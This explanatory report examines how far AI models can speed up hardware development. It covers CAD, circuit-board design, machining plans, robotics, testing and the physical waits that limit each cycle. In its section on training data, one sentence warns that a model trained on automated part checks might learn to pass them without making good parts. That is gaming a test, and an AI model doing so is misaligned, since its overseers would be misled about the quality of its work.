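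The consultants Berchez and Pfeffer (2026) go further. In *How to reduce cycle time in Hardware Scrum?*, they write that waiting normally takes up 90 percent or more of development time, and they blame a lack of management commitment rather than physics. If a job has 10 days of work and 90 of waiting, halving the waiting cuts the total from 100 days to 55, while halving the work cuts it only to 95. It therefore makes sense to look at the queues first. But Berchez and Pfeffer give no data, and they compare total time with hands-on time. A scanner that spends six weeks in a test chamber needs almost no hands-on work, so nearly all of that test would count as waiting.

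Overlapping stages removes some waits, but it can create others. Eclipse recommends building and breaking the most difficult subsystems before the whole product is ready, so that manufacturers learn from them while changes are still cheap. By contrast, it says, Tesla designed the Model S before working out how to build it, which led to a slow production ramp and nearly bankrupted the company. Some Chinese carmakers overlap stages in a riskier way, by ordering hard tools before the drawings are final, which commits them to a design before they have the test results. If a test then reveals a fault, the toolmaker has to patch a steel tool or start again.

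Some steps could be faster if manufacturers spent more. The body-tooling supplier said that going much below 70 days would mean switching from cast tools to ones made of steel plate. Those take only 15 to 20 days, but they cost more and carmakers will not pay for them. Even with more spending, machining, cooling and curing take time, and so do tests that have to run for a set number of hours or kilometres.

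The Chinese figures give a rough idea of how much more time carmakers could save. If building the first prototype takes 70 days and testing it through the seasons takes a year, the two steps take more than 14 months. That is about a quarter of a 54-month schedule, and better organisation, reuse and faster design could shorten the rest. In an 18-month schedule, the same steps take up about four-fifths of the time. The year of testing is only partly a physical limit. A carmaker could follow a hot June in China with a cold July in the mountains of New Zealand, but the draft rules would still require at least a year.

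## How much of the hardware cycle can AI already do?

AI models can now do nearly all the design work for a simple electronic device, from the shape of its case to the code it runs. They are less reliable at planning how a factory should make the device, and people still do most of the building and testing. Models have improved so quickly that tests from earlier in 2026 probably understate what the newest ones can do.

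### A device designed in less than a week

The fullest example so far is in OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, a post from 3 November 2026. The company's hardware team tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released in September, could create a device without anyone editing the design directly. The result was a device for talking to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

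A Chinese news report on the project, 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026), lists what the model did. It worked out what functions the device needed and styled the outside, drawing on toys, games and OpenAI's recent collaboration with the company Work Louder. It designed the case and the internal structure that holds the components, chose those components, and laid out a circuit board to fit inside. It also designed the user interface and wrote the firmware (the code that runs on the device itself) and the software that connects the device to Codex.

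Two employees did all this as a side project in less than a week. A contract manufacturer then took less than a month to make a small batch of prototypes, so building the device probably took longer than designing it.

The design was not ready for mass production. OpenAI said it would need several rounds of review and revision because Astra had not always allowed for tolerances, the limits of the manufacturer's equipment, or details that matter during assembly. Berens had a similar problem with his lamp when he left a cable's length out of the specification. An experienced engineer can catch some of these faults on a screen, but others may not appear until production starts.

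Astra therefore sped up the stage before the validation builds, which cheap prototyping tools had already made quite like software.

OpenAI's engineers also use its models for everyday work on robots and computing equipment. The models create and edit 3D designs, prepare drawings for manufacturers, set up simulations and review other people's designs. The hardware team's use of the models has grown 23-fold since February, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This growth shows how much engineers rely on the models, but it doesn't measure how much sooner they finish a product.

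### Drawing the part

Early AI tools for 3D design produced a surface that looked like the requested object. Stevenson (2026), in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*, explains that this was no use for mechanical parts because the dimensions always came out wrong. Newer models write the steps for building the object in a computer-aided design (CAD) program. If the scanner's clip comes out too thin, an engineer can change one number in the steps and rebuild it.

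BenchCAD tests this skill with a core set of 100 cases covering six kinds of task (Stevenson, 2026, *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*). In some, the model rebuilds a part or an assembly from engineering drawings or pictures. In others, it wires up a circuit board. By September, models had near-perfect scores on an earlier version. Scores on the two latest versions are lower but rising fast.

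| Model | BenchCAD version | Set-up | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0 | Highest reasoning level | 0.594 |
| Newer internal OpenAI model | 2.0 | Not stated | 0.875 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 | Anthropic's own tools | 0.444 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | Anthropic's own tools | 0.835 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | Standard | 0.754 |

BenchCAD warns against comparing scores between the two versions or between different set-ups, so the table cannot show whether OpenAI's internal model is better than Fable 5.2. But Anthropic's score nearly doubled from one release to the next in the same set-up.

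A high score means that a model can accurately reproduce a shape someone else has chosen. The designer of the scanner's clip has to choose the shape, which means deciding how far the clip should bend and where the mould will open. Models do much worse on some broader tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of demanding professional work in eleven fields, including hardware design and chip design. The best model scored 12 percent across all eleven fields, and the score for hardware alone could be higher or lower.

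### Designing the circuit

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in one respect, in that its model designed three different devices and all of them worked. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that a little over a year earlier, the company's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board. Anthropic then began training Claude with Diode Computers, a company that designs and makes boards. They started with simple tasks, such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts it needs to run.

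For the new test, Claude Fable 5.2 designed a speakerphone, a voice assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports that the model started from a short request and produced the specifications, circuit diagrams, board layouts, firmware and parts lists. Diode then assembled the devices under the model's direction, and none of the circuits needed correction.

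Much of the difficulty in laying out a board comes from lack of space, since two copper tracks on the same layer cannot cross. When the tracks on the speakerphone's board became too crowded, Claude moved some signals to other pins on the chip, which left more room. On the hub, it redrew the tracks where connections crossed. It also routed and spaced the USB and Ethernet connections so their signals would keep the right timing.

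Three working devices are too few to establish a success rate. If one design in four failed, all three would still work 42 percent of the time. EconoTimes also notes that the prototypes have not been shown to be durable or to meet commercial certification standards. In PCB Gym, an internal test of placing components and routing the tracks between them, Fable 5.2 scored 69 percent, up from 25 percent for Fable 5.

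OpenAI had advertised a similar skill in September, saying that Astra could turn a circuit diagram into a finished layout in KiCad, a free design program. In *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, Posch (2026) asked whether this worked only under controlled conditions, like most automatic routing software. Diode's boards came from a different model, but they are good evidence that AI layouts can work outside a demonstration.

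Reusing proven designs makes the task easier. Diode has built a library of circuit modules for Claude, some of which have already been through environmental testing and volume production. Each module comes with a proven layout, manufacturing data and notes from earlier projects. Claude then mainly has to connect the modules and make the whole system work, much as a Chinese carmaker fits a new body to an existing platform. Hobbyists can do something similar with parts they buy. *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) describes how Claude designed a replacement for a synthesizer module that Svensson wanted but that was always out of stock. Claude chose a ready-made audio computer as the core and designed the circuitry around it.

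OpenAI reported on 18 November that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and in processor designs based on the open RISC-V standard. OpenAI is now using the same approach on AMD's hardware. Better circuits make a chip faster or cheaper to run, but they don't shorten the months it spends in the fab. Catching the faults that force a respin would save the most time.

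### Planning how to make the part

A 3D model defines the shape of a part, but a machinist still has to decide how to hold the metal, which tools to use and what to cut first. Karvonen, an AI researcher who had machined prototype parts for rocket engines, asked the leading models for such a plan in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025). He chose a slender brass part that most machinists would consider routine.

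Most of the models could not even describe the part. They missed holes and flat faces, or added holes that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it found most of the main features in only about one attempt in four. Some of these models scored as well as human experts on a standard test of visual reasoning, which suggests the test was a poor guide to practical work.

Even when Gemini read the shape correctly, its plans would have failed. It usually proposed clamping one end of the part in a block, machining the exposed features, then turning the block and drilling a hole, but the block covered the end that needed the hole.

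Gemini also overlooked how easily the part would bend. The part was 3/16 of an inch thick and more than ten times as long, so a cutting tool would push it aside or make it vibrate. When Karvonen asked about this, Gemini suggested pressing a support against the free end. That is the textbook answer for long parts, but the pressure can bow thin brass. Machinists learn from their mentors to start with a bar 3/4 of an inch thick and cut it to its final size in one deep pass, whereas textbooks generally recommend several light passes. The bar is four times as thick as the finished part, which makes it 4⁴, or 256, times as stiff, so the uncut metal next to the tool holds the part steady.

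Karvonen judged the plans by reading them. In 2026 Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo, built a test that a computer could mark, described in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Models received drawings of two parts to be made on a lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and had to return an ordered list of operations for each. A program applied 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks to each plan, such as whether rough cuts came before fine ones and whether the final diameters were within tolerance.

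The models did several things well. They usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the tolerance range. Andy also offered them a bar long enough for the part but with only 5 millimetres left for gripping the bar and cutting off the part. Every model rejected it every time. Gemini flagged one small hole to the designer as unusually shallow, but still planned it as drawn.

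Other mistakes would have ruined the part. Models sometimes did not reset the lathe's position display after trimming the end of the bar, which would make every later measurement wrong. They confused a 12-millimetre diameter with an 8-millimetre one. Most models usually did not cut far enough along the bar to leave room for separating the finished part.

A plan that passes 95 percent of the checks therefore usually still contains at least one error that makes it fail. If a model has a 98 percent chance of getting each step of a 40-step plan right, and its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole plan right only 45 percent of the time. Real mistakes are not fully independent. Forgetting to support the end of the bar makes several later checks fail too, so a model that learned to do this one step reliably could improve its score considerably.

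The models sometimes produced a workable plan for the easier part but never for the harder one. On the harder part, they often reasoned at great length without returning anything the program could score, and Claude Opus 4.6 did this especially often. Andy then let the models review their own answers with no advice, one sentence of advice, or 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. None of these raised the scores.

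Developers have since released newer versions of the models in both tests. The latest ones would probably misread fewer dimensions, since Fable 5.2 is much better than its predecessor at rebuilding parts from drawings. But rebuilding a part from a drawing does not require knowing how thin brass behaves under a cutting tool. Astra's trouble with manufacturing limits and tolerances suggests that practical knowledge of production is still a weakness.

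### Operating the machines

Once a machinist has a good plan, a computer-controlled lathe or milling machine can do the cutting by itself. It follows a program of positions and speeds, usually written in a language called G-code. An AI system would not need to steer the tool, but something would have to load the metal, change the tools and remove the finished part. Andy expects that connecting this equipment into a mostly automated machine shop would cause many unforeseen problems.

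Robots could do some of the loading and assembly if AI could control them well enough. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from July, tested language models on several robots, most of them simulated. In some tests the model chose every movement itself. In others it wrote a program to control the robot or trained a controller by trial and error. In the easiest arrangement, it gave instructions to a controller that someone else had trained.

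The models mostly failed when they chose the movements themselves. The best one completed only 5.5 percent of a robot arm's kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The simulation also had to pause while each model computed its next command, because a walking robot needs about 83 commands a second and the models produced one every two and a half to five seconds.

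Models did better when a trained controller handled the movements. In eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot, the best model scored 54 out of 100. On robot-arm tasks, a trained controller generally did better alone than with a language model supervising it. But the strongest language models helped with tasks the controller could not complete alone.

Astra's release two months later changed researchers' expectations. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who gave the model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By its fifth attempt, it had painted an impressive copy. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a test of robot control, ahead of models built for robots. It chose the gripper's positions directly, which earlier general-purpose models had done badly.

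Astra still stops for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that its abilities had shocked people in the field, but that "currently it's not very useful." Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, said it does not react well enough to sudden changes in its surroundings. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a smaller onboard model in case its internet connection failed.

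A language model's slow responses matter less for an arm fixed to a bench than for a walking robot, because the arm does not have to keep its balance between commands. The humanoid was the hardest robot to control in the study by Berman and colleagues. They think it is already plausible for language models to run bench-mounted arms in laboratories and light manufacturing.

Factory work also requires a very high success rate. The robot that sewed denim shorts succeeded 90 percent of the time. A robot that packed a car part every 30 seconds with a 96 percent success rate would still fail about five times an hour. It might manage without help if it could notice a dropped part and pick it up again, but it would need a worker nearby if its failures jammed the line.

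Packing is part of making more copies of a proven design, where the robot can repeat the same task for months. A robot that built prototypes would have to assemble a scanner it had never handled, from parts whose shapes had changed since the last build.

### Testing the product and finding faults

AI can already do some of the checking needed before anyone builds a prototype. OpenAI uses its models to set up simulations for its own hardware, and it has begun a research project with the carmaker Mazda. IT之家's *OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (2026) says the two companies will use the models in car design and in evaluating designs by simulation.

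A language model alone can't check a circuit diagram with enough certainty, according to Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), an article contributed by the company E-Sharp. The scanner's chip, for example, might come in two versions with nearly the same name, one accepting 5 volts and the other only 3.3. If the model uses the wrong version's datasheet, it will approve a board that destroys the chip. An ordinary program can compare the voltages reliably once it has the correct figures.

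After the prototype arrives, the model needs measurements. If the scanner switches itself off whenever someone pulls the trigger, an AI model can read the firmware and circuit diagram within minutes and suggest that the laser is drawing too much current. A technician still has to attach a probe to the right point, pull the trigger and record the voltage. If the suggestion is wrong, the technician has to test the next one.

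Newer models seem to be better at learning from such results. Berman and colleagues gave models a few simple control problems, including a pinball game that none of them had seen before. On the first try, older and newer models did about equally well on average, but the newer ones improved much more after seeing the results of their first attempts.

This may also explain why self-review did not help in Andy's test. The models only reread their own plans, so they learned nothing new about the part or the lathe. With Anthropic's tools, Fable 5.2 could run its CAD design, see the result and correct it, and Stevenson credits part of its BenchCAD score to this. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, AI will improve a design fastest where it can get results quickly, and with a moulded part it may have to wait ten weeks for a result.

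### Why is it harder to train AI for this work than for programming?

AI companies have made models good at programming by training them on a great deal of code and then letting them practise. The model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and training rewards the programs that pass. Physical work lacks much of the data and automatic testing that this method needs.

AI has far fewer records to learn from in manufacturing than in software. Programmers leave behind their code, its tests and a history of every correction, but a machinist who changes the order of the cuts because a part bent may leave no record of the change. Karvonen says this is because writing down every such decision would take too long and a beginner learns faster by working beside someone experienced, not because machinists are keeping secrets. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design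 and Test* (Pearce, 2026) identifies a shortage of specialised data as a main obstacle to using AI for circuit boards too, along with the difficulty of connecting AI to existing design software.

Physical practice is also slow and expensive. Suppose a model needs a million attempts to learn a skill. If testing a program takes ten seconds, ten computers can finish in 12 days. If machining a part takes 20 minutes, ten lathes running day and night need almost four years. A company could rent a thousand more computers in an afternoon, but a thousand more lathes would be much harder to find. Mistakes also break things. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars' worth of damage while he was learning, and he says a single error can cost hundreds of thousands.

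It is often hard to tell automatically whether an attempt succeeded. Karvonen gives the example of badly applied waterproofing, which may cause rot only years later. Machining is one of the easier cases, because a measuring machine can check a part's dimensions within minutes. The program in Andy's test can also mark any number of plans without anyone cutting metal. But an engineer has to write the checks for each part, and a model trained on them might learn to pass them without learning to make good parts.

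Simulation could give AI models much of the practice they lack. Karvonen notes that existing software can accurately simulate most cutting on computer-controlled machines, so a model could make thousands of mistakes without breaking a tool. Many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator, and even a good one can leave out the friction or wear that causes a fault. Williams expects researchers to use Astra to build new simulations and produce training data for robots, which would make both cheaper.

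Machine shops may also have more records than AI companies have used so far. Andy suspects that old hard drives in workshops around the world hold an "incredible" collection of drawings, inspection documents and the G-code that produced each part. A model could learn from these how successful machinists turned a drawing into a sequence of cuts. The collection would have gaps, because shops are more likely to keep programs that worked than those that failed, and customers may own the drawings. The G-code also records what the machine did but not why.

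A third source is robots that share what they learn. In 2023 Google researchers trained one of the first language models to control a robot arm directly, using 130,000 recorded demonstrations. If a thousand robots each made 20 attempts an hour, they would record 160,000 in one eight-hour shift. An improvement learned from one robot's mistakes could reach all the others overnight. But a company would first need a thousand robots doing useful work, and if they all packed the same car part, they would learn little about assembling a scanner.

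Astra's success with robot arms is some evidence that models need less of this specialised data than Karvonen feared, since a general-purpose model briefly outscored models designed for robots. Karvonen also allowed that AI systems doing AI research might find ways to learn from far fewer examples. But robot control is a favourable case, because a camera shows within seconds whether the gripper has picked up the part. Finding out whether a clip will snap after a year of use requires waiting for the result or relying on a test that predicts it.

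## If design work became almost instant, how much faster would the cycle run?

Instant design alone would speed up most hardware cycles only modestly. The scanner part, for example, needs four weeks of redesign, ten weeks for a new mould and two weeks of testing. If AI made the redesign instant, each round would take 12 weeks instead of 16. The cycle would run 1.33 times as fast, and a team could complete four rounds a year instead of three.

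### The limit on a single round

The gain depends on the serial share, *p*, which is the fraction of the cycle spent on steps that faster design work does not shorten. If the rest of the cycle runs *s* times as fast, the whole cycle runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

For the scanner part, *p* is 12/16, or 0.75. As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speedup approaches 1/*p*, or 1.33. The table applies the formula to three of the physical changes described earlier, and to a programmer who spends two working days writing a change and an hour testing it.

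| Kind of change | Serial share | Design 10 times as fast | Instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software change | 6% | 6.5 times | 17 times |
| Existing mould recut | 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| New mould | 75% | 1.29 times | 1.33 times |
| New board with a 52-week microcontroller | 93% | 1.07 times | 1.07 times |

For the new mould, making design ten times as fast already saves nearly as much time as making it instant. A team whose AI drafts a part in three days would therefore gain little from one that drafts it in three minutes. OpenAI's voice device took under a week to design and under a month to build, so it is probably already near the point where faster design would save little more time.

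Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper on how much a computer gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI, where the serial share is the part of a job that is new enough to need human thought. It also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, that extra capacity can be used to do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. A company with instant design could develop ten scanner accessories at once instead of one. It would sell more products, but each would still wait 12 weeks for its mould and tests.

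### Fewer rounds or shorter ones?

The formula describes one round, but most products need several. Suppose the scanner needs six rounds before it is ready to sell.

| Change | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 16 | 96 | 1 |
| Instant design | 6 | 12 | 72 | 1.33 |
| Half as many rounds | 3 | 16 | 48 | 2 |
| Each round half as long | 6 | 8 | 48 | 2 |
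| Instant design and half as many rounds | 3 | 12 | 36 | 2.67 |

Halving the number of rounds saves as much time as halving the length of each round, but it is cheaper. With a $40,000 mould for each round, three rounds cost $120,000 and six cost $240,000. Instant design also wouldn't be enough to halve the length of a round, because it would save only four of the eight weeks needed. The other four would have to come from faster tooling and testing.

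One advantage of short rounds is that an unexpected fault causes less delay. If the last planned test reveals a fault that takes one more round to fix, a team that planned three long rounds finishes after 64 weeks, while a team that planned six short ones finishes after 56.

AI could therefore help more by reducing the number of rounds than by speeding up the design work in each. Teams can try to reduce the number of rounds by choosing better trials, learning more from each one, running many at once or replacing some with simulation. They can also use AI to cut the waiting within each round.

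### Choosing better trials

Automated laboratories provide the best measurements of how much it helps to choose trials well. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to pick the next. The algorithm is usually Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the outcome of every untried experiment and how uncertain each prediction is, and the algorithm picks the experiment that looks most likely to beat the best result yet.

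*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of these labs, mostly in materials science. The typical algorithm needed a sixth as many experiments as the method its designers compared it with. Individual reductions ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

Most of these comparisons were with random choice, which no engineer would use to design a clip. Comparisons with people show smaller gains. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, human experts took 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm took 10. Another study compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists trying to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists ever did.

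That result is discouraging for anyone who makes moulds, because few hardware teams get beyond the first five trials. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage over random choice usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. A clip with four adjustable dimensions would need 40 to 80 trials to reach that peak. At one new mould every 16 weeks, 40 trials would take more than twelve years.

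Language models may do better with few trials because they can bring general knowledge to a problem. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) tested this with food colouring. A robot tried to match a target by mixing red, yellow and blue dye with water and measuring how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Either Bayesian optimisation or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures, with 48 rounds for each target. Each round took about five minutes.

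| Target | Rounds needed by Bayesian optimisation | Rounds needed by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | no match in 48 | 11 |

The researchers did not tell Claude that the problem involved colour. Claude began with an equal mix of the four liquids, then tried each liquid alone, and fitted several standard curves to the results. The Bayesian method had to begin with 12 random mixtures. It needed only nine more mixtures on the first target, so Claude's lead may have come mostly from a better start. A better start cannot explain the result on the third target, where the Bayesian method failed even after choosing 36 mixtures itself. Each method had only one run per target, so the size of Claude's advantage is still very uncertain.

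*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) reports a gain of about the same size in a chemistry test. An AI agent chose which samples to measure in a replay of stored data. It reached the best reaction conditions in about seven measurements, compared with an average of 14.5 when the order was random.

Dye mixing suits this approach because it follows simple, regular laws, and a few well-placed measurements capture most of its behaviour. The strength of a clip also follows known laws, but no known law predicts whether the moulder will mix in too much recycled plastic.

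### Learning more from each trial

A team can also reduce the number of rounds by measuring more in each one. In the earlier example, a scanner fails its drop test after ten changes, and there are 55 possible causes if each change and each pair of changes is counted. A test that only passes or fails can at best halve the list, so finding the cause could take six tests. If a high-speed camera shows the clip coming loose before the housing cracks, one drop may cut the list to two or three. AI can help by going through thousands of frames or sensor readings that an engineer would not have time to examine.

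Random variation limits how much engineers can learn from one trial. If identical clips vary in strength by 20 percent, one test cannot show whether a new shape is 5 percent stronger. In simulations, Adesiji and colleagues found that noise sharply increased the number of experiments needed when small changes in the settings had large effects. The usual remedy is to repeat the test or improve the equipment, which intelligence alone does not do.

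### Trying many variants at once

Even if each round takes 12 weeks however clever the designer is, the team can test many designs in each round. AI makes this more practical by removing the labour of drawing them all. Each extra design adds less than the last, which limits the benefit.

If a team chooses *n* designs at random, the best one has a 50% chance of beating more than a fraction 0.5^(1/*n*) of all possible designs. That fraction is 93% for ten designs and 99.3% for 100. Suppose the strength of possible clip designs follows a bell curve with an average of 100 newtons and a standard deviation of 10 newtons, and each design needs its own $40,000 mould.

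| Designs tried at once | Typical strength of the best | Cost of moulds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 newtons | $40,000 |
| 10 | 115 newtons | $400,000 |
| 100 | 125 newtons | $4 million |
| 1,000 | 132 newtons | $40 million |

A second round can improve the result far more than extra designs in the first. Suppose the team tries ten clips, takes the best, and then tries ten variations that differ from it as much as the first ten differed from the average. The best of these would typically reach about 130 newtons, for $800,000. Matching that in a single round would take several hundred moulds. Real variations on a good design would probably improve it less, but the team would still gain from seeing the first results before choosing the second set.

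In 2025, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a large parallel search for a way to make a standard test protein outside living cells as cheaply as possible. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how the model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making the protein, which Ginkgo's robots then prepared and measured. The system tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, and the best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698.

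Those 36,000 trials took place in only six rounds, so GPT-5 could adjust its designs in response to results only five times. Each mixture generally had to stand for 20 hours before the robots could measure it, and up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six such waits in a row would take about a week. The rest of the six months went on other work, including running hundreds of plates of samples. People also had to reformulate ingredients that the robots could not dispense accurately and buy new ones that GPT-5 had suggested, although most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale.

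The last three rounds took two months and produced the record. Before those rounds, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, fuller measurements from each experiment and the paper describing the previous record. They had also improved two of the main ingredients. Because so much changed at once, we cannot tell how much of the jump in results came from better reasoning or richer data.

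Like a printed clip, the cheap trials were also an imperfect guide. The winning mixture made about ten times as much protein in a test tube as in the tiny wells the robots used for screening, probably because more oxygen reached it, so the researchers had to retest the best candidates in larger containers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the gain applies to one protein so far and that the work still needed experienced people to handle ingredients and improve procedures.

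Chemists can run thousands of trials like these because each uses only 0.02 millilitres of liquid. The nearest equivalent for a clip is a mould with several cavities of slightly different shapes, which might let engineers test four or eight versions in one round, but nobody can do the same cheaply with a car body.

### Replacing trials with simulation

A simulation too inaccurate to replace physical tests can still save time by showing which designs are worth testing. Adesiji and colleagues cite a search for the toughest version of a small barrel-shaped structure, in which engineers first calculated roughly how each shape would behave under load. Physical tests still determined which shape was toughest, but an algorithm that started from those calculations needed only a tenth as many tests as the same kind of algorithm without them.

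Eliminating physical rounds is much harder. Suppose a new scanner has 20 faults and a simulation has a 90 percent chance of catching each one. The simulation will miss two on average, and it has only about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of catching all 20. So the team would still need to build real scanners, and usually to run a further round to check the corrections. Cutting six rounds to two or three looks plausible if engineers understand the product's physics well. To eliminate every round, they would need a simulation that captures everything important, including how the factory behaves.

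### Cutting the waiting

Some of the 12 weeks that remain after instant design are spent waiting, and AI could shorten these waits without speeding up any physical process. An AI agent could ask twenty toolmakers for quotes in the same minute, check every day whether a supplier is running late, and order a scarce microcontroller as soon as the designer starts to consider it. If three of the mould's ten weeks go to waiting for quotes, approvals and a free machine, removing those waits would cut each round from 12 weeks to nine. Three rounds would then take 27 weeks instead of the original 96, which is 3.6 times as fast.

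An agent that asks for the next free slot can help one customer, but if every company has one, the slots go to different companies and the average wait stays the same. Shortening the queue for everyone takes spare capacity. In the earlier queueing example, the average wait fell from 57 days to 12 when machines were busy 80 percent of the time instead of 95. Handling the same work at 80 percent requires about 19 percent more machines. The toolmaker would have to pay for them, and although the price seems small, customers would get most of the benefit. AI could also help by predicting demand and spreading out orders, but that would not fix a shortage of materials such as glass fabric.

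### Learning curves

Manufacturers keep improving a product after the design is finished, and economists describe the result with a learning curve. It relates the cost of a unit to the total number ever made, *Q*:

unit cost is proportional to *Q*^(−*b*)

A larger *b* means faster improvement. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical case in which cost falls by 20 percent each time total production doubles, so *b* is about 0.32. If the 1,000th scanner costs $100 to make, the 2,000th costs $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 8,000th about $51. Cost halves when total production reaches about 8.6 times its starting level. A factory that makes 1,000 scanners a month completes the first doubling in one month, the next in two and the next in four, so cost falls more and more slowly unless monthly output grows.

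Defects at the car plant described earlier followed almost the same curve, falling by about 19 percent per doubling.

Making more copies of a product does not in itself reduce its cost. Someone has to notice a problem, try a change and keep it if it works. McNerney and colleagues use cumulative production, which is easy to count, as a proxy for the number of such attempts, and note that researchers dispute whether it is the best proxy. If AI allowed more attempts per unit made, cost could fall faster than past cost curves suggest.

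### Why connected parts slow improvement

McNerney and colleagues tried to explain why cost follows this curve and why some technologies improve faster than others. In their model, a product has many parts, each with its own cost, and changing one part also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it. An attempt at improvement works like this:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Give it and every part that depends on it new random costs.
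3. Keep the change if the total cost of those parts has fallen, and otherwise undo it.

The first case is a part that nothing else depends on, whose cost can be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a cost of 0.1, one random attempt in ten lowers the cost, and a successful attempt halves it on average. At 0.05, only one in twenty succeeds. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, which produces a learning curve with *b* equal to 1.

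Now suppose that changing the part also changes two others, and all three cost 0.1. An attempt succeeds only if the three new costs add up to less than 0.3, and the chance of that is 0.3³/6, or about 1 in 220. Most changes that improve one part make another worse. The general result is

*b* = 1 / (γ × *d*)

where *d* is the number of parts that change together and γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If γ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts when *d* is 1, eight times as many when *d* is 3, and 64 times as many when *d* is 6. The typical fall of 20 percent per doubling corresponds to γ × *d* of about 3. The total number of parts makes no difference to *b*, so in this model a large product made of independent parts improves faster in the long run than a small one whose parts all affect each other.

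When some parts have more connections than others, the part that improves most slowly eventually accounts for most of the cost. Progress then comes in large steps with long gaps between them. In the scanner, the slowest-improving part might be the circuit board, since changing its shape can affect the housing, the battery and the flow of heat.

If the model is right, reducing the connections would speed up improvement without depending on intelligence. Diode's library of proven circuit modules and the carmakers' shared platforms both reduce them. However, a standard module is often larger or more expensive than a circuit designed for one product.

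This simple model assumes that designers try changes at random and remember nothing, and McNerney and his co-authors concede that an "intelligent designer should be able to do better". *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology, through which a discovery in one field can suddenly improve designs in another. These models are therefore least reliable for estimating how much a better designer would change the curve, which is the question that matters most for AI.

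### Can intelligence replace experiments?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to speed up science enormously but not without limit. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he applies the same reasoning to intelligence, which adds little to a project that is waiting for an experiment. He argues that experiments and hardware design have a built-in delay, and that researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot work out by logic.

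Amodei still forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because too many things would have to go right first time. The tenfold speedup relies largely on parallel work, since he thinks many of the important discoveries do not depend on each other. Under Amdahl's law, a single project could run ten times faster only if its serial share were 10 percent or less, and for the scanner's mould it is 75 percent. For manufacturing, his argument therefore supports a forecast of many more products better than a forecast of each product arriving ten times sooner. He also expects AI to find ways round the limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. The manufacturing equivalent would be a process that needs no mould.

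Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, puts more weight on people and organisations. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he says that AI will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress. Mistakes there have serious consequences, so people are slow to let a system make them. His example is the self-driving car, which he notes in a presentation took decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems and would remain even if AI learned to improve itself.

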